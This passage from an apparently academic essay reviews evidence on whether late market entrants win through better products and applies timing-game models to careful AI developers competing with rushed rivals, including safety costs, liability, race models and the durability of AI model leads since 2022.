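In the models, a follower can earn more because it uses the extra time to build a better product. Business writers often describe real markets the same way. *Pioneer advantage* (Cahill, 1996), for example, describes later entrants that "waited watchfully" through a new product's useless early years and then took the market by imitating and improving. This description combines three claims that have different levels of support. There is good evidence that late entrants sometimes win, less evidence that they win because of quality, and very little evidence that they chose to enter late.

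### How often the first entrant loses

Until the early 1990s, most of the evidence favoured pioneers, the first firms to sell in a new product category. Much of it came from PIMS, a database in which businesses report on their own markets. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of around 30 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for early followers and 13 per cent for late entrants.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that these figures were misleading. The database covers only firms that survived, so the average leaves out pioneers that failed. It also relies on one person in each business to say whether the business was a pioneer. People at successful firms tend to remember their firm as the first, and 52 per cent of respondents said their business was a pioneer.

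Golder and Tellis instead reconstructed the history of 50 product categories from 450 articles and 125 books, preferring sources written while each market was new. They had enough information on 36 of the categories to measure how the pioneer had done:

- 47 per cent of pioneers had failed, meaning that their original brand was no longer on sale in the category.
- Their average market share in 1990 was 10 per cent, counting failures as zero. Among survivors it was 19 per cent.
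- Only four of the 36, or 11 per cent, were still the top seller.

In the categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer stayed on top for five years.

These numbers show that being first doesn't secure a market for good, but not that it is a handicap. Golder and Tellis analysed about 500 brands in 50 categories, or roughly ten per category. If ten brands had equal prospects, each would lead its category 10 per cent of the time, with an average share of at most 10 per cent. By that rough standard, pioneers did about as well as other brands.

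The study's most quoted result compares pioneers with the firms that had the largest share when sales first grew quickly. These early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and five years after it in the post-war categories. Only 8 per cent of them failed, their average share was 28 per cent, and 53 per cent still led their categories. Tellis told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that rushing to be first "is not necessarily important".

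But the comparison is uneven because Golder and Tellis picked the pioneers by their entry date and the early bestsellers by their success. A firm that entered 13 years late and sold nothing is in neither group. To learn whether entering late helps, one would have to follow all the late entrants, including those that failed.

The study also measures market share, while the models are about lifetime profit. A pioneer with no sales in 1990 may have done very well while it had no rivals, and Golder and Tellis acknowledge that some of the failed pioneers may have earned a good return. In the earlier example where the follower earned 77 per cent more, the leader took in about four fifths of its revenue before the follower arrived. A survey of market shares decades later would miss all of that revenue. A large share doesn't guarantee profit either. RCA still had the highest share in colour television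 sets when its owner, General Electric, sold the business because it didn't make enough money.

The results also depend on how categories are defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox, which entered in 1959, as a late entrant in copying machines, nine years behind 3M's Thermofax. Someone who treats plain-paper copying as a separate category would call Xerox the pioneer. A big enough improvement in quality can look like a new category, and the late, strong entrant is then counted as a pioneer. Golder and Tellis chose broad categories for a similar reason, since if every subcategory counted, each market leader could be called the pioneer of its own.

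Lilien and Yoon (1990) studied industrial products in France and found that the third and fourth entrants did better than both the first two and those that came later. They used a convenience sample, so we can infer little from it about how common the pattern is.

### Whether the winners had better products

Golder and Tellis found that pioneers failed in 67 per cent of the categories of durable goods, such as dishwashers and video recorders, and in 28 per cent of the other categories, such as chewing gum and canned milk. They attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. The difference may reflect the importance of quality, though they didn't measure it.

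Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, tested this idea more directly. They call the benefit of entering later, with newer technology, a vintage effect, and worked out how large it has to be to outweigh the advantages of being first. They compared their model with data on 36 categories. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where vintage effects were large. For 12 of the categories, they also measured what consumers cared about. Pioneers did worse where consumers cared more about quality and better where consumers cared more about variety.

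We would expect this pattern from a model of improving products. But twelve categories is a small sample, and electronics and food markets differ in many other ways. The two studies are probably not independent evidence, because Golder worked on both and both use 36 categories.

*First to Market, First to Fail?* (Tellis and Golder, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1996) attributes lasting success to a broader set of factors: vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets. Only innovation is directly about having a better product. Such a list is also easy to draw up once the winners are known, since the histories of successful firms are full of persistence and vision, but many firms that failed were presumably persistent too.

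The most detailed evidence on quality comes from prescription drugs. In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) tracked monthly sales and marketing for 13 brands in two US drug categories during the 1970s and 1980s. They asked 32 physicians to rate each brand on its dosage, effectiveness, side effects and range of uses. In both categories, only the second brand to enter had a significantly higher overall rating than the pioneer.

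Both of the better drugs overtook the pioneer in monthly sales. They gained users faster, and more of the people who tried them kept using them. As they spread, they slowed the pioneer's growth and made its marketing less effective. The nine later brands that were no better than the pioneer had no measurable effect on it.

Monthly sales still favour the late entrant in this comparison, because they leave out the years when the pioneer sold alone. Multiplying the monthly averages that Shankar and colleagues report by the number of months each brand was on sale gives the totals:

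| | Category 1: pioneer | Category 1: better late entrant | Category 2: pioneer | Category 2: better late entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months on sale | 157 | 86 | 124 | 87 |
| Prescriptions in the last month | 0.99 million | 1.72 million | 0.83 million | 1.54 million |
| Total prescriptions | 157 million | 92 million | 91 million | 91 million |
| Total marketing spending | $193 million | $189 million | $209 million | $127 million |

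In the first category, the better drug was still 65 million prescriptions behind after seven years on the market. At the last month's rates, it would have needed another seven years to catch up, even without discounting later sales. In the second category, the better drug entered three years after the pioneer instead of six. It had just drawn level, and its maker had spent about 40 per cent less on marketing. We can't tell which firm earned more without prices and development costs, but the late entrant's position is clearly much stronger in the second case. Shankar and colleagues likewise note that a late entrant can match the pioneer's sales and still earn less over its lifetime.

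The pioneers also kept more of their sales than would be expected from the standard model of quality competition, in which the weaker product loses customers when a better one arrives. One pioneer's sales in the last month were about equal to its average over the whole period, and the other's were above its average. Physicians seldom moved patients from a drug that was working, so the new drug mostly competed for new patients. This is a strong form of the switching costs discussed earlier.

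The better drugs were also the earliest of the followers, so their success might have come from timing instead of quality. Shankar and colleagues estimated the two effects together. A brand's potential market was larger the higher its quality rating and smaller the later it entered, while the rate at which users came back depended only on the rating. They calculate that a brand rated 2 per cent above the pioneer could enter 38 months after it and still have the same potential market. For a brand rated 15 per cent higher, the figure was 118 months.

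Each extra percentage point of quality therefore offsets about six months of delay. The absolute figures are less believable, because the same formula implies that a brand no better than the pioneer could enter 26 months late without any disadvantage. The estimates rest on 13 brands, and a percentage on a scale from "very poor" to "very good" has no natural meaning. In both categories, a better late entrant had overtaken the pioneer, so the study can show how such entrants win but not how often they do.

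Quality seems to help early entrants too. Golder and Tellis cite Robinson and Fornell's earlier study of surviving consumer-goods businesses, in which pioneers averaged a 29 per cent market share. Once Robinson and Fornell controlled for product quality, price, advertising and a few other factors, being a pioneer no longer had a positive effect. The surviving pioneers may have done well because their products were good rather than because they came first.

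### Whether the winners chose to wait

Showing that a firm gained by waiting requires knowing that it could have launched earlier and decided not to. None of these studies has that information. Golder and Tellis give separate dates for the first working model and the first sale in each category, but not the date when the eventual winner could first have entered. A late entrant may have been waiting, or it may have had the idea late, lacked money, or not existed earlier.

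Pawlina and Kort name three cases in which a second entrant with a better product took much of the pioneer's market: Westinghouse after Edison in electricity generation, the Boeing 707 after the De Havilland Comet in jet aircraft, and Lotus 1-2-3 after VisiCalc in spreadsheets.

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979 for the Apple II. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in January 1983 for the IBM PC. Its main advantages were probably its speed, which came from being written specifically for the IBM PC, and its ability to draw charts and sort records without a separate program. Lotus took in about $53 million in 1983, its first year of sales. In 1985 Lotus bought Software Arts, the company that had written VisiCalc, and stopped selling VisiCalc.

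So the early product was weaker and the late one won, and quality was very likely a large part of the reason. But the case differs from the models in several ways:

- Lotus was not the second entrant. SuperCalc and Microsoft's Multiplan were already on sale, so entering after VisiCalc with a newer program was not enough to win.
- Much of the improvement came from the IBM PC, which didn't exist until 1981. Lotus could not have built the same product in 1979 by working longer. In Bohlmann and colleagues' terms, this was a vintage effect.
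- VisiCalc was on the IBM PC from the start and could have been first with a better version. Its authors and its publisher instead spent much of 1983 and 1984 in a legal dispute with each other.

Lotus did not hold back its product either. Its founder, Mitch Kapor, had earlier written charting software that VisiCalc's publisher sold as a companion to the spreadsheet. He founded Lotus in 1982 and launched 1-2-3 within about a year, so the gap between the two products came from his later start.

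Handheld computers followed a similar pattern. Apple launched its Newton in 1993 with handwriting recognition that often misread what people wrote. Palm's Pilot came out in 1996 and sold far better. It did less than the Newton, but it was smaller and cheaper, and it read handwriting reliably because users learned a simplified alphabet. The Newton was more advanced by most technical measures, which shows how hard it can be to rank products on a single scale of quality. Palm had also entered early, with software for the Zoomer, another handheld that launched in 1993 and failed, so the Pilot was its second attempt.

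Bayus, Jain and Rao (1997) studied this industry in *Too Little, Too Early*, which treats the launch date and the product's performance as a joint decision. The title fairly describes the first handhelds. A single industry can illustrate such a model but can't test it, particularly when the model was built with that industry in mind.

Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company, is the closest example of deliberate waiting in this literature. Golder and Tellis repeat an account in which it generally let Sony innovate, then entered on the strength of its manufacturing and marketing. Its nickname was a pun meaning "electronics that have been copied". If the account is right, Matsushita chose to follow, but it gained from cheap imitation and efficient production. Its position was therefore different from that of a firm that uses the delay to develop a better product at its own expense.

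Entry dates are also a poor statistical guide to the effects of waiting, because firms choose when to enter partly based on their own strengths. A company with large factories and a famous brand can risk entering late, and it would probably have done well at any date. We therefore learn little from its success about what a weaker company would gain by copying its timing.

### What racing does to quality

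The models also predict that firms competing to be first will launch too early, with worse products. This prediction is easier to test, and the best evidence comes from science. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists upload their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The archive also records when a team collected its data and submitted the finished structure. Hill and Stein could therefore measure both speed and quality, which is rarely possible for commercial products.

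Their sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they predicted how many citations each structure would attract from what was known about the protein beforehand. They then compared projects near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th), leaving out structures from publicly funded groups that had less reason to race:

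- The promising projects were about 4 percentage points more likely to end in a race between two teams, from a base of around 6 per cent.
- Teams finished them more than two months sooner, when the average project took about 21 months from data collection to submission.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of each structure, in case promising proteins are simply harder to solve, and their results changed little. In a 2024 draft of the paper, they also compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition and are slightly less complex on average, yet their structures were over 0.2 standard deviations worse.

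The publicly funded groups provide a better check on whether difficulty explains the low quality of promising projects. Their task is to solve a wide variety of structures, and only about 20 per cent of their work appears in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists. Quality declines less on promising projects in these groups than among other scientists, whereas the decline would be the same if difficulty explained it. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers in several fields responded to more competition by planning faster work with fewer quality checks.

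The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. The dates used to measure speed exclude the time a team spends growing protein crystals, which can be the longest part of the work. When Hill and Stein compared only projects run by the same lead scientist, the difference in quality fell to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear, while the difference in time was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the lost quality may therefore come from rushing work that the dates don't cover, or from something other than haste.

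Most of the lost quality was eventually recovered, because other teams solved the same structures again. But improving a structure usually takes a new experiment. That costs about $120,000, which is more than it would have cost for the first team to take longer. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971.

Even a modest penalty for coming second seems to be enough to make careful people hurry. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure received 21 per cent fewer citations. According to a 2023 draft of the study, they were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all.

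Scientists usually can't see how far their rivals have got, so they rush in case somebody is ahead, whereas a firm in the models sees its rival launch and can then take its time. Scientists also compete for credit, which goes largely to whoever publishes first, while customers can move to a better product that arrives later. The study is therefore good evidence that racing lowers quality, but it has little bearing on whether a late, careful firm would be rewarded.

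### Timing games in the laboratory

Experimenters can control who knows what and how much each role pays, which firms and scientists can't. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, let players compete for a single investment whose value rose and fell at random, and the first to invest took everything. As the theory of preemption predicts, players facing rivals invested at far lower values than players who were alone, and the player with the lowest cost usually invested first.

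Tiokhin and Derex (2019) ran a similar test with a research game in which players could gather more information before answering or answer early to beat a rival. Players who competed to be first gathered less information. Hill and Stein propose the same mechanism for structural biology, where it is difficult to tell competitive projects from hard ones, a problem the game avoids.

Fewer studies look at games in which each player wants the other to go first. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013) had pairs of players decide when to leave a market that could support only one of them. The player with the higher costs usually left first, at close to the predicted time. This supports the earlier suggestion that the firm losing more from a standoff will give in first, although the players were deciding when to leave a market rather than when to launch a product.

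Kováč and Schmidt, in *Timing Games* (2026), studied a version of matching pennies in which players choose when to move as well as what to play. One player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so whoever moves second can see the first choice and win. The experiment confirmed some of their predictions. The second player in this game gains only from information, and waiting does not produce a better product to sell in any of these four experiments.

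## When waiting would pay for a careful AI developer

The timing models describe a product by one number, its quality, and buyers value every unit of it. Buyers of an AI system value some of a careful developer's work and not the rest, so quality has to be split into three parts before the models can be applied:

- Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do.
- Reliability is how consistently it does them, as far as buyers can notice.
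- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is protection for everyone else, such as the people who would suffer if a customer used the system to write malware.

Only capability and reliability earn revenue, so together they make up the q in the models.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that markets usually reward safe products, because buyers avoid dangerous ones or pay less for them. They argue that this reward is weaker in AI, partly because the harm often falls on third parties. If software for assessing defendants before trial is biased, the defendants suffer more than the buyer. Safety work can also make a product worse for its buyers, as when a developer limits the speed of a self-driving car.

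The same work can also serve both groups. Faulty brakes endanger drivers as well as pedestrians, so people who pay for good brakes protect pedestrians too.

### What unpaid safety work costs a follower

Suppose a careful developer spends a share s of its effort on safety that buyers don't pay for. The quality buyers do pay for grows by 1 − s per unit of time instead of 1. A rushed rival does no such safety work and launches at date q1, which stays fixed for now.

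In Dutta and colleagues' example, the follower's revenue is proportional to the quality gap. The careful follower only reaches its rival's launch quality at date q1/(1 − s). It then develops for another 1/ρ, as an ordinary follower would, but opens a gap of only (1 − s)/ρ. Its profit is the ordinary follower's profit multiplied by

(1 − s) × e^(−ρ·s·q1/(1 − s))

The first factor comes from the smaller gap and the second from the later launch. When the leader launches in year 7.4 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, setting s to 0.2 makes the factors 0.8 and 0.83. The careful follower launches in year 19.3 instead of 17.4 and keeps 66 per cent of the profit. The follower's advantage in this example was only 3.5 per cent, so spending 2 per cent of its effort on safety is enough to remove that advantage.

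That example relied on sales to customers who wouldn't really buy. The table adds the two versions in which customers can choose not to buy, again with the rival's launch date fixed.

| Example | Rival's launch | Rival's profit if s = 0 | Follower's profit, s = 0 | s = 10 per cent | s = 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys, free development | year 7.4 | 369,000 | 382,000 | 317,000 | 254,000 |
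| Voluntary purchase, free development | year 7.1 | 278,000 | 278,000 | 235,000 | 193,000 |
| Voluntary purchase, development costs 39,200 a year | year 3.8 | 54,000 | 95,000 | 47,000 | −2,000 |

The rival's profit changes by less than a tenth in every row as s rises to 20 per cent.

The follower in the last row starts with by far the largest advantage, but it loses that advantage once safety takes 8 or 9 per cent of its effort. At 10 per cent, its revenue is only about 14 per cent lower, but it still has to pay for ten years of development, so its profit halves. At 20 per cent, it doesn't recover its costs.

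In the second row, the follower has no advantage to lose, but it could spend far more on safety and still stay in business. Cheap development therefore makes it easier for a careful firm to survive, even though followers get their advantage when development is expensive.

A developer could also hire more people for safety work instead of slowing down everything else. In the last row, a 20 per cent share for safety would mean spending 49,000 a year instead of 39,200, and the follower would earn about 35,000. In this example, the developer earns more by hiring than by slowing down, provided the extra people can work in parallel.

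### Whether the careful firm gets to follow

So far the rushed firm has always launched first. But if both firms know that one of them is careful, the rushed firm may be able to outwait the careful one.

In the example with costly development and a safety share of 10 per cent, leading becomes more profitable than following for the careful firm in year 4.2. The rushed firm, which skipped the safety work, would still much rather follow at that point, because the careful firm's product would be weaker than one from an equally fast competitor. The rushed firm therefore holds back, and the careful firm does best to launch a little before year 3, earning 34,000. The rushed firm gets the second-mover advantage, following in year 8.7 with a better product and earning 139,000.

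The careful firm could force its rushed rival to launch first by committing to a release standard it can't meet before about year 5.5. But the rival, expecting a slow follower, would work longer on its own product and launch in about year 4.3. The careful firm would then earn only about 26,000, less than if it had launched first.

This reversal happens only if each firm knows how careful the other is and reasons backwards from later years. A rushed firm under pressure to show revenue might launch first anyway. Still, the table favors the careful firm by assuming a fixed launch date.

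### Whether buyers can see the difference

A careful developer can recover some of its costs if its careful work makes the product more reliable and buyers notice. In the example with costly development, suppose this work takes 20 per cent of the developer's effort and the rival's launch date is fixed. The developer can then match its rival's profit only if well over half of the careful work improves the product for buyers as much as ordinary development would.

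Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge how safe an AI system is. Most people can't evaluate aviation software, and they will find complex machine-learning systems just as difficult. Developers and regulators also have trouble measuring safety. If buyers can't tell a careful product from a rushed one, they won't pay more for the careful one, however much they value safety.

A long lag gives the rushed product time to fail publicly before the careful one arrives, and buyers can learn from those failures. This helps the careful firm if buyers blame the product rather than the technology. But a serious failure might instead lead to heavy regulation of the whole industry, which would hurt the careful firm too. Askell and colleagues also point out that waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor strategy when the damage could be irreversible.

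### Whether customers are still available

Even modest switching costs can remove a follower's advantage before it has done any safety work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes one way such costs could arise. In its model, an established developer charges a low fee at first, so a business customer uses its AI model more. That use produces learning specific to the developer, which makes the customer more likely to stay. The developer can also keep a competitor out by committing to a low later fee. The commitment has to be binding, because otherwise the developer would raise the fee once the competitor stayed away.

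But customers don't always have to choose just one product. In *Markets for Models* (2025), a consumer can buy several AI models and decide how much weight to give each. A late entrant then only needs to add something to what the customer already has. That makes entry easier for a careful developer, but the customer may keep using the rushed product too.

### Whether the developer can afford to wait

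Even if it does no safety work, the follower with costly development spends about 385,000 before it launches in year 9.8 and starts earning. The leader spends 147,000 before its launch. After its launch, the follower takes in about 91,000 a year, enough to justify the wait at an interest rate of 10 per cent.

If investors demand a 12 per cent return from the follower, its lifetime profit falls from 95,000 to about 12,000, and it launches more than a year earlier to limit the loss. Investors could easily ask for that much more from a developer that has no revenue and whose rival is already selling. A company with profits from other products is better off because it can pay for the wait itself.

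### Races with only one winner

A careful follower also needs the market to stay open after the first launch. In many models of AI competition, it doesn't. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first AI, and nobody sells a second one. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

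A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards that rival. Losing is therefore as bad as a disaster only when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. But with n equal teams, a team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

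With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams take more risks when they know how capable they are. In the first two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's.

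A loser that could still sell a product later would behave like a team with low enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though they don't model a market. The careful follower earns 47,000 while its rival earns 54,000. If those profits were the only stakes, enmity (e) would be about 0.13, and two teams would choose full safety whenever µ exceeded about 0.26. At maximum enmity, µ would have to be at least 2. Competition can therefore become much safer even if the follower earns slightly less than the leader.

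Models of states racing for military technology support the same conclusion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance has a larger effect on the chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivalry is only moderately hostile, or the state that has fallen behind is not very capable, that state holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up.

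Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often have the advantage, and that firms would then have less reason to neglect safety. They describe their analysis as covering more pessimistic cases, where being first is worth at least something. The late-mover advantages they list are copying the first firm's research, knowing more about the market, facing clearer regulation and being more flexible. But a firm would get all of these by entering late, even if it had rushed its product instead of developing it carefully.

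They also list conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One is that a company loses little if its rivals don't reciprocate. A profitable market for late entrants would help limit those losses, since a company that was alone in keeping its promise could still sell its product. The benefit disappears if progress comes in sudden leaps, because a developer whose system was years ahead of the next best could use it to undermine competitors, and customers' preferences would hardly matter.

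*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, includes one in which an executive must either delay a launch for safety work or rush it. In this scenario, regulators will probably standardize on whichever system is adopted early, and the executive does worst by being the only one to wait. The scenario therefore assumes lock-in. If customers could switch later, waiting alone might not be the worst result.

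### Paying the follower more

Certification, public procurement and liability could all raise a careful follower's profit. The following figures show how large the increase would have to be for waiting to pay in the example with costly development, when the rushed firm launches in year 3.8.

Certification would let buyers pay for safety they can't see for themselves. To match its rival's profit, the careful firm would need about 2.5 per cent more revenue with a safety share of 10 per cent, and about 23 per cent more with a share of 20 per cent. Buyers might pay the smaller premium out of caution, but they would need a strong reason to pay the larger one when most of the benefit goes to other people.

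A government could provide the same money by buying only certified products. At a safety share of 20 per cent, a contract would have to add about 16,000 a year to the careful firm's revenue from the day it launches. If the government signed the contract early, the firm could also use it to raise money for the wait.

Liability helps the careful follower indirectly, by making the rushed product more expensive to sell. Suppose the rushed firm would charge 4.3 for its product without liability, but now expects to pay damages of 1 a year for each customer. With a safety share of 10 per cent, the careful firm can then raise its price from 20.4 to 20.7. The careful firm's revenue grows by nearly 3 per cent, about enough to match what its rival earned without liability. The rushed firm loses about a tenth of its customers, and would also pay damages for its years alone in the market.

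These payments depend on whether courts can trace the harm. Askell and colleagues note that some harms, such as declining trust in online information, are too diffuse to blame on one company, while others might be too large for any company to pay for. A firm that can lose only what it owns has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of failures.

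### Harm while the careful product is late

Even if the careful developer survives, people use the rushed product while they wait. In the example with costly development and a safety share of 10 per cent, the rushed product has 3,500 customers from year 3.8 until the careful one arrives in year 10. If switching is free, all of them then switch to the careful product. The rushed firm cuts its price from 13.1 to 4.3 and sells to about 1,950 people who had bought nothing before.

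In the standard model, the weaker product always keeps a third of unit sales, so even a much better product from the careful firm wouldn't drive the rushed one off the market. Over the first 20 years, the arrival of the careful firm's product reduces use of the rushed one by only about a quarter, compared with a market where the careful firm never enters.

If the careful firm launches first instead, nobody uses a rushed product until year 8.7. After that, the rushed product is the better one and makes up two thirds of sales. Over 20 years, the total use of rushed products is about the same whichever firm launches first.

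Other kinds of competition can drive the weaker product out of the market. In *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (2025), two firms sell models that make false-positive and false-negative errors. If one firm has lower rates of both, and its lead is smaller on false negatives than on false positives, the other firm leaves the market. The remaining firm has to keep its price low, because a higher one would let its rival back in. A careful firm could win this way only by making fewer of the errors that buyers care about, so protecting third parties wouldn't be enough.

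Counting customers also makes sense only if each one adds a similar amount of risk. Some of the worst possible harms would happen once and affect everyone. If a rushed product had a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster each year, the chance of one before the careful product arrived would be about 6 per cent, and the careful firm's later success would not reduce that chance.

### Using the delay

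In the closest recent model of AI release timing, a lab delays release to protect people rather than to build a better product. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that can both find and exploit software flaws. Attackers need fewer steps than defenders, who have to build, test and distribute a patch, so giving both sides a better system at the same time doesn't help defenders much and makes attacks more frequent. If the lab gives the system to defenders first, they can start patching while attackers still have the previous generation.

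The lab in this model chooses how many weeks to keep the new system from attackers. Its payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed cost for each week of delay. For Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best delay is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. They obtained the capability estimates from a panel of simulated experts run on GPT-5.1, and they chose the weekly cost of delay themselves because no public data could establish it, so the specific figure of 24 weeks is less well supported than the case for some head start.

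Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, and no published model seems to apply timing games with improving products to AI safety. A combined model could replace the fixed weekly cost with the follower's profit curve. If the follower with costly development continued ordinary development for 24 weeks past its best launch date, its profit of 95,000 would fall by only about 600, because the product would keep improving. If it instead had to spend those weeks testing a finished product without improving it, its profit would fall by about 15,000.

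## What AI releases since 2022 show about waiting

Several AI developers are known to have held back a working system, and most have said why. Histories of other markets rarely record whether a late entrant could have launched sooner.

### Claude and LaMDA in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, had a working version of its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. He worried about starting a race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway.

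Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in 2026 that an earlier release could have pushed other companies to launch without proper safety checks. He also called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

Anthropic waited about half a year to release Claude. There is no public test of the 2022 version, so we can't tell how much better or safer the wait made Claude. Even after the wait, Claude was not the best product on the market when it came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and no model overtook GPT-4 for almost a year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress.

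The delay didn't achieve its stated aim for long either, because the aim depended on OpenAI waiting too. Anthropic was in much the same position as the structural biologists who can't see how far their rivals have got. Waiting may have delayed the race by three months, but only if an earlier Claude would have led OpenAI to launch sooner.

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that a company of Google's size had to be careful because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that the system would give wrong answers that sounded right. Entrepreneur reported Dean as saying that Google had to act "more conservatively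 than a small startup" but also wanted to get the technology into real products.

It did so within months, announcing its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opening it to the public in March. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google had waited while it had no visible rival, then hurried, and suffered the embarrassment it had been trying to avoid. The wait doesn't seem to have produced a better or safer product.

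Google could recover from this mistake because it had large profits from search and advertising. By November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in Epoch AI's data, although OpenAI overtook it about three weeks later.

Both companies held back before anyone had launched a comparable product, so neither was a follower in the models' sense. Both then released their own products within four months of ChatGPT's release.

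### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one index and records which released model scores highest. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

These leads are measured by model. A company's lead can last several times as long, because the company can replace its own leading model with another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Its models also appear to have led almost without a break from December 2025 to June 2026.

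Some changes of leader also mean very little, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, however small. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5, another OpenAI model, with a score of 150.5 against 150.0. The margin of error on each score is several points.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests two explanations for the pattern. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that took rivals a long time to match. Competition has also become fiercer, with smaller improvements arriving more often.

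At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a seven-week monopoly is worth only about 1.3 per cent as much as a permanent monopoly on the same product. In the earlier example with costly development, the leader's six-year monopoly was worth about 45 per cent as much. If AI leads last only about seven weeks, being first is a poor reason to release a weak product.

But the follower's reward shrinks too, because the next product soon overtakes its own. In the first section's example, a follower with a product twice as good catches up in revenue in seven eighths of the time the leader had the market to itself. After a seven-week monopoly, the follower needs about six weeks, so a typical lead would be just long enough. If its product is only 10 per cent better, price competition cuts its revenue so much that it needs about 54 weeks after the same monopoly. No model in Epoch AI's data, not even GPT-4,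 has led for that long.

This calculation assumes that the best model is a monopoly whenever no other model equals it. It also assumes that quality can double, but a benchmark index can't be used to say that one model is twice as good as another. And customers may not care about the same things the index measures. I would only conclude from the calculation that small, frequent improvements are bad for a developer who plans to arrive late with one much better product.

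The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, is another way to measure a lead. From January to May 2026 it averaged four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects other estimates, and Epoch AI has also compared American with Chinese developers:

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
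| Open-weight behind closed models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight behind closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese behind American models, general capability | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

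The four-month figure is based on a lenient test, in which an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

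A developer that finishes a model and leaves it unchanged for four to six months can therefore expect that, by launch, customers will be able to download one about as good. To stand out, the developer would have to keep improving its model during the delay or offer something the index doesn't measure.

The same lags suggest that if American developers all agreed to delay their next models, Chinese models would catch up in about seven months on average. It could take longer if Chinese developers learn partly from the American models on sale, since the delay would then slow them down too.

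In cybersecurity, the lag is just long enough for the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated for defenders, with little room for error. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model in this area, has already turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### What the delays of 2026 produced

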